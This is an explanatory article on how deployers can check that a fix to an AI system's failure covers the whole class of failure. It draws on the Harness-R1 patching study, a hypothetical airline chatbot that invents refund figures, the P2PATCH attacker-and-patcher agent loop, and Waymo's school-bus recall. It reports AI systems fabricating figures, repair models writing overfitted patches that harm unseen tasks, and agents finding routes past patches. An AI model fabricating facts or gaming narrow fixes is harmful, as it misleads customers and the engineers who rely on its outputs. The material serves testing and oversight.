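An engineer should find it easier to spot a common pattern in ten reported failures than in one. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could use ten failures to write patches that also worked on new tasks. The patches changed the *harness* of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, but not its weights. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its actions and returns the results.

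The small model bought products on a simulated website, did chores in a text-based household, and answered questions from a database. For each kind of task, an AI repairer read the records of ten failures and wrote one patch. Shao and colleagues then applied the patches to the other 1,270 tasks and repeated the experiment with two more sets of failures.

| Repairer | Average change in success on unseen tasks, in percentage points | Patches that took effect |
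|---|---|---|
| A 9-billion-parameter model trained to write patches | +8.9 | 9 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without special training | −0.4 | 6 of 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without special training | −4.3 | 8 of 9 |

The two untrained repairers were far larger models, instructed to write reusable patches and not to encode the answers to particular tasks. Even so, on new tasks, one model's patches did slight harm on average and the other's did clear harm. Patches by the same two models had raised average success by about 1.5 points in the main experiment, where Shao and colleagues reran the tasks that the failures had come from.

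The trained repairer probably did better because its training rewarded patches that worked and penalised regressions. After each patch, Shao and colleagues reran the whole batch of tasks, including those the small model had already completed, and rewarded the repairer for the change in the average score. If a patch repaired two tasks and broke three, the reward would generally be negative. The reward depended only on tasks in the batch, so it did not directly penalise overfitting.

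One of its patches is an example of a good repair. The small model kept pressing "Buy Now" before choosing a colour or size that the customer had asked for. In one failed task, it bought a hairpiece without selecting black-brown. The trained repairer blocked any purchase that was over budget or missing a required option, whereas a narrow patch would have told the model to select black-brown for that product. Completed tasks in that batch of ten rose from two to five, including the two that had already worked.

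General advice did not help reliably. Telling the small model to review and revise its own work, a technique called Self-Refine, lowered its average success rate from 44.3% to 41.8%.

The comparison favoured the trained repairer, which had practised on about 1,500 sets of failures from the same three kinds of task, while the larger models had one attempt and could not test their patches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rerunning tasks helps than that small models are better repairers. An airline would also find such training difficult. A simulated shop can check automatically whether the model bought the right hairpiece, but no program can check a refund answer unless somebody has written down the correct one.

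### Why the narrow patch usually wins

A single complaint has many possible explanations, from a wrong help page to a model that invents figures. A patch for any of these might correct the answer in the complainant's conversation, and so would a filter that addresses none of them. Replaying the conversation therefore can't show which patch fixed the cause.

More examples narrow down the possible causes. If the lookback also finds an invented voucher date, a mistake on the refund page can't be the whole explanation. But in many organisations, the person who writes the patch never sees the lookback's results, or has to finish the patch before the lookback starts.

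Organisations also tend to reward the narrowest patch that works. An engineer can block one question in an hour with almost no risk of breaking anything else. Finding the cause may take weeks, and a broader repair needs more testing and could itself cause complaints. If managers measure how quickly staff close complaints, the engineer who blocks the question scores better. The next customer who gets a wrong answer then opens a separate complaint, which may go to somebody else.

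A narrow patch can also look successful because no new complaints arrive. Suppose 400 customers would get the wrong deadline in the next six weeks, and the airline's block prevents this for 40 of them. If one in 200 of the remaining 360 complains, the airline should expect about two complaints, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that it will receive none. Any complaints will also come late, because customers discover the mistake only when they try to claim after the 30-day limit. For at least the first month, the airline would probably receive no complaints whether the patch worked completely or not at all.

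A narrow patch is still sensible when people are losing money. The airline can block the question within an hour, just as Google sensibly removed a misleading summary while it reviewed the others. But closing the case at that point is a mistake. The airline could record both the date it stopped the reported error and the date it repaired the cause, and judge its engineers on both.

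## How can a deployer tell whether the fix covers the whole class?

A deployer can tell whether a fix covers the whole failure class only by trying it on new cases. The airline therefore needs a *held-out test*, made up of cases the engineers did not see while writing the patch. It also has to read a sample of later conversations, because customers will ask things that no test includes.

### What goes into the test

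Suppose the fault is the model's tendency to invent figures. A good test then has five parts.

| Part | Airline example | Result the airline wants |
|---|---|---|
| The reported case | The complainant's saved conversation, replayed many times | "30 days" every time |
| Rewordings | "How long have I got to get my money back?", in several languages | "30 days" |
| Other cases from the lookback | Questions that produced an invented baggage fee or voucher date | The true figure, or an admission that the assistant doesn't know |
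| Near neighbours | A fare for which 90 days is correct; a request for the last date to claim | The same correct answer as before |
| Regression suite | Ordinary questions about everything the assistant handles | No worse than before |

Rewordings and near neighbours test much the same things as the generalization and locality measures used in model editing. The lookback cases matter most for detecting an overfitted patch, because they share the fault but may have nothing else in common with the complaint.

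Engineers should run every case on the old version first. If the old assistant already answers a lookback question correctly, a correct answer from the new one isn't evidence that the patch worked. They also need a third result besides pass and fail. If the help-page search is down during the test and the assistant replies "please try again later", the reply contains no invented figure, but it shouldn't count as a success.

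The regression suite is the hardest part to interpret, because a patch can do damage too small to notice. Detecting a drop like the 3% that one prompt line caused in Claude Code takes thousands of runs if the deployer compares total scores. A more efficient method is to give both versions the same tasks and look only at those where the result changed. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 tasks used to succeed and now fail, while 10 used to fail and now succeed. The net drop is only three percentage points, but if the patch made no difference, the 50 changes should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times. Engineers can then read the 40 failures to see what broke.

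### Why whole groups should be held out

Holding out a random fifth of the 2,404 wrong answers that the lookback confirmed makes the test much too easy. Suppose those answers cover twelve topics, and the engineers repair the assistant by adding a help page for every topic they see. All twelve topics will almost certainly appear among the cases they work from, so the held-out fifth contains no new topics and the patch scores close to 100%. But when a customer asks what it costs to bring a dog, the model still invents a fee because no help page covers dogs.

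If the airline instead sets aside three entire topics, the engineers write nine pages, and the patch fails on the three topics without one. The patch should fail, because the model still invents figures when it finds no page. A patch that stops the model from guessing in that case would pass.

The same applies to languages and types of customer. If 2% of customers write in Polish, a random sample of 300 conversations contains about six in Polish, and a patch that fails on half of them lowers the overall score by only one percentage point. The airline should hold out at least one language and score each group separately. It should do the same for travel agents and bereaved passengers if they ask about different rules. It should also keep each customer's conversations together, since people repeat themselves.

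Holding out groups leaves the engineers with fewer examples to learn from. The result is also less precise than the number of conversations suggests. Five hundred held-out conversations on three topics are closer to three pieces of evidence than to five hundred about how the assistant will handle a new topic. As with a lookback's search, each new version of the patch needs fresh test cases.

### Trying to make the failure come back

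A test written in advance contains only the variations its writers thought of. A deployer can also give the repaired system to someone whose job is to make it fail again.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) automates this for security flaws in ordinary software. One AI agent writes an attack that exploits a known flaw, and a second agent patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for another way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. If it finds one, the second agent has to block that too, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

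The researchers tried this on 101 known flaws. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped the original attack. It found 68 such attacks, and they didn't become noticeably harder to find. After one success, the chance of another in the next round was 37%, and it was about half in the last two rounds, although few runs got that far. Four runs were still producing new attacks when they reached the limit. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't rule out attacks that a different attacker, or the same one with more time, might find.

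The 41% is an upper limit on attacks that differ in substance, because the system rejected exact repeats but had no automatic check for old attacks in a new form. But a better attacker with more time might have defeated more of the patches. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A stronger model would be better at both jobs, so it's hard to guess how it would change the figure.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also wrote separate attacks that neither agent saw. A single attempt at repair blocked 78.1% of them on average, counting only attacks that the software's official fix also stops. Repeated rounds raised this to 84.7%, but cost $2.09 per flaw instead of $0.45. About 15% of the unseen attacks still worked, including on programs that had survived every attack the agents came up with, so attacks found during the repair can't replace a held-out test.

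Human programmers leave similar gaps. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found at least one related attack that appeared to get past the official fix. Maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

These figures don't carry over directly to chatbots, because a computer can check whether an attack on a program worked, but a person has to judge whether a refund answer is right. The method is still easy to copy. The airline can ask a colleague who did not write the patch to spend an afternoon trying to get the assistant to invent a figure, by asking about things no page covers, pressing it for an exact number or raising the deadline late in a long conversation about something else. The airline should add every successful attempt to its permanent test. In the experiment, the patching agent could not edit or delete the attacks, and the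 airline's engineers shouldn't be able to remove awkward test cases either.

### How many clean conversations are enough?

After the fix goes live, the airline can read a random sample of new refund conversations and count how many contain an invented figure. Before the fix, about 1.4% did. If the fix did nothing, the chance that *n* random conversations would all be free of invented figures is 0.986ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 214. So 214 conversations without an invented figure are reasonable evidence that the fix has helped.

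They are poor evidence that the patch has fixed the fault, because the true rate could still be almost as high as before. By the rule of three, the airline needs about 6,000 clean conversations to show that the rate is below 0.05%. Even at 0.05%, the assistant would mislead 100 customers over another six weeks with as many conversations as the last six.

| What the airline wants to show | Clean conversations needed | Time to collect them | Time to read them |
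|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below the old 1.4% | 214 | About an hour | 3.6 hours |
| Below 0.2% | 1,500 | 8 hours | 25 hours |
| Below 0.05% | 6,000 | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 9 weeks | 5,000 hours |

The times assume 200,000 refund conversations every six weeks and a minute to read each. A busy chatbot collects conversations quickly, so most of the effort goes into reading them. For a failure that affects one conversation in 100,000, sampling is impractical, and the airline has to try to cause the failure deliberately.

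A good repair can also fail this test. If the patch has cut the rate to 0.01%, the chance that 6,000 conversations are all clean is only 55%. The airline can allow for this by reading about 9,500 conversations and accepting at most one error. That gives the same assurance about the 0.05% limit, and the good repair passes 75% of the time. But the airline has to choose the number before it starts, because if the staff keep reading until the figures look good, a bad patch will eventually pass by chance.

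If reviewers notice only 80% of invented figures, 6,000 conversations become 7,500.

As in the lookback, the airline can avoid most of this work by reading only replies that contain a figure. If about 43,000 in every 200,000 conversations still contain one, about 1,300 clean replies with figures are as informative as 6,000 clean conversations drawn from the full set. Staff should still read some replies without figures, in case the patch has made the assistant refuse questions it used to answer.

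All of this assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones. Few customers ask about cancelled flights in a quiet week, so a sample from that week with no errors is weak evidence about what the assistant will tell people after a storm.

### Waymo's repair for stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the best-documented case of a company announcing a repair before there was evidence to show whether it worked. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus.

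On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It paused, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side while children were getting off. That month, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (MPR News, 2025). On 17 October, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this one incident. But the cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

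Waymo later explained the cause to the regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car might stop for a school bus, classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo's engineers identified this regression in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and on 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule.

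Meanwhile the school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence from cameras it had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 5 November Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that the cameras had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during the morning and afternoon school runs. Four days later NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop, and whether it planned a *product recall*, the formal campaign to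 repair a defective product (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo kept the service running. It announced a recall on Friday 5 December, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Other sources give different dates because they refer to different steps. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) puts the recall on the following Monday and NHTSA's acknowledgement on the Thursday. The filing is dated Wednesday 10 December and covers 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

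### Did the repair work?

Some or all of the five violations after Waymo's letter may have involved cars still running the old software, so they don't show that the repair failed. Waymo began sending out the update on 5 November, the day of the letter, and finished on 17 November. The last of the district's 19 recorded violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Going by the district's description of the letter, Waymo sent it too early.

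The later violations are better evidence. The Texas Tribune reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and had issued 25 tickets by early March.

| Period | New violations in Austin | Expected at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 (1.5 a week) | |
| 15 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | About 9, allowing for two weeks of holidays |
| Mid-January to early March | 1 | About 10 |

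The five violations up to mid-January show that the update had not solved the problem. They are only weak evidence that it had helped, because there was about a 12% chance of five or fewer even if nothing had changed. The figure for the following weeks is much more encouraging, although tickets and recorded violations may not match exactly. Waymo had also had more time to make changes by then. In early December it had taken two cars to an Austin parking lot for a four-hour session with seven of the district's buses, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News.

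At least one of those later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car correctly stopped for an Austin bus and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars in unclear situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

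Waymo's update was meant to stop the cars from prioritizing "don't block the bus" over "stay still". It could have worked perfectly without preventing this. Earlier violations also suggested more than one cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the August software, all from 25 September or later, while the Austin and Atlanta districts had recorded a combined 25 violations by mid-November. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Atlanta's began in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

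NHTSA avoided this mistake by defining the problem by what the cars did. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, it asked about every known allegation of a car passing a bus that was loading, unloading or showing its stop arm, whatever the reason. It also asked about the role of remote assistants, nearly six weeks before the January incident. A deployer monitoring a repair should likewise track what the system does, because a test limited to the known cause can pass while the same failure keeps affecting people.

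### Waymo's answer and the latest outcome

In December 2025 Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that they had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. It reported no collisions connected with the fault. Human drivers set a low standard around school buses. Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus on 12 January, and the Austin district still records about 7,000 illegal passes a year. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to whether Waymo should have suspended the service, but it doesn't show whether the repair worked.

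On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA wants to find out what caused these later incidents and has not concluded that the repair was inadequate.

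NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix sounds worse than the Austin figures, where only about a quarter of the violations did. NHTSA must be counting incidents that the districts have not made public. Its totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A majority of incidents after the fix also doesn't mean a higher rate, because the cars had driven for nearly a year since the update, in more cities, compared with only about two months between the faulty release's wide deployment and the end of the repair. To compare the rates, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, which it asked Waymo in December 2025.

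St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Waymo also wanted further discussion of how recalls should work for vehicle software that changes over time. If the claim about citations is right, it is good evidence of improvement since autumn 2025, when Austin alone was recording about six violations a month. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer detects the violation.

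### Who should do the checking

Waymo's own monitoring found the first incident that the company attributes to the August software, and the company had decided on the update before Austin's lawyer wrote. But the public evidence that violations were continuing came from cameras Waymo did not own. Without those cameras, the district would have had only the letter of 5 November to rely on.

Waymo had received the evidence one ticket at a time. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that the company paid each ticket on time while the violations continued. "The Waymos were not learning," he said, contrasting them with human drivers, who tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

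An airline's customers have no equivalent of a bus camera, so the best substitute is a record that the chatbot team doesn't control. The claims department, for example, can note every customer who blames a late claim on a wrong deadline, and send the list to someone outside the chatbot team. The airline could also pay an outside firm to test the assistant with questions, without warning. Neither would catch everything, but both would let people other than those responsible for the fix judge whether it worked.

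### When to close a report, and when to reopen it

The airline can close the complainant's own case as soon as it has put her right. It should keep the wider one open until:

- engineers have shown that removing the cause stops the error, or have recorded that they could not find the cause;
- the airline has told and repaid the people the lookback found, and has estimated how many it missed;
- the repair has passed on held-out groups, near neighbours and the regression suite;
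- somebody outside the team has read the planned number of new conversations, and the errors are within the agreed limit.

Installing the patch on every copy of the system doesn't show that the fix covers the whole class. Waymo finished installing its patch on 17 November 2025, but the evidence about whether it worked took months to arrive. At Austin's earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so they would have been the first real sign of improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen below one violation per school year would take three school years without a violation in Austin, or less time if other cities kept equally good records.

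The airline should reopen a closed case if it finds evidence that the fault began earlier than it thought or affected people the lookback did not cover. Engineers should also rerun the permanent test whenever they change the model, the prompt, the search or the help pages, and reopen the case if an old failure returns. An apparently unrelated change can bring back an old failure, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug. After reopening a case, the airline needs a new lookback covering the time since the repair, because more people may have been misled in that period.

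New complaints need more judgement. If the airline has accepted an error rate of up to 0.05%, it should expect as many as 100 wrong answers every six weeks. If one affected customer in 200 complains, that would produce an average of about 0.5 complaints. A single complaint is therefore unsurprising, though staff should still correct the answer and check what caused the error. The airline should reopen the case if it gets three or more complaints in six weeks, because the chance of that is only about 1.4% even at the highest rate it accepted. If a failure could kill a child, the deployer should reopen the case after one recurrence.
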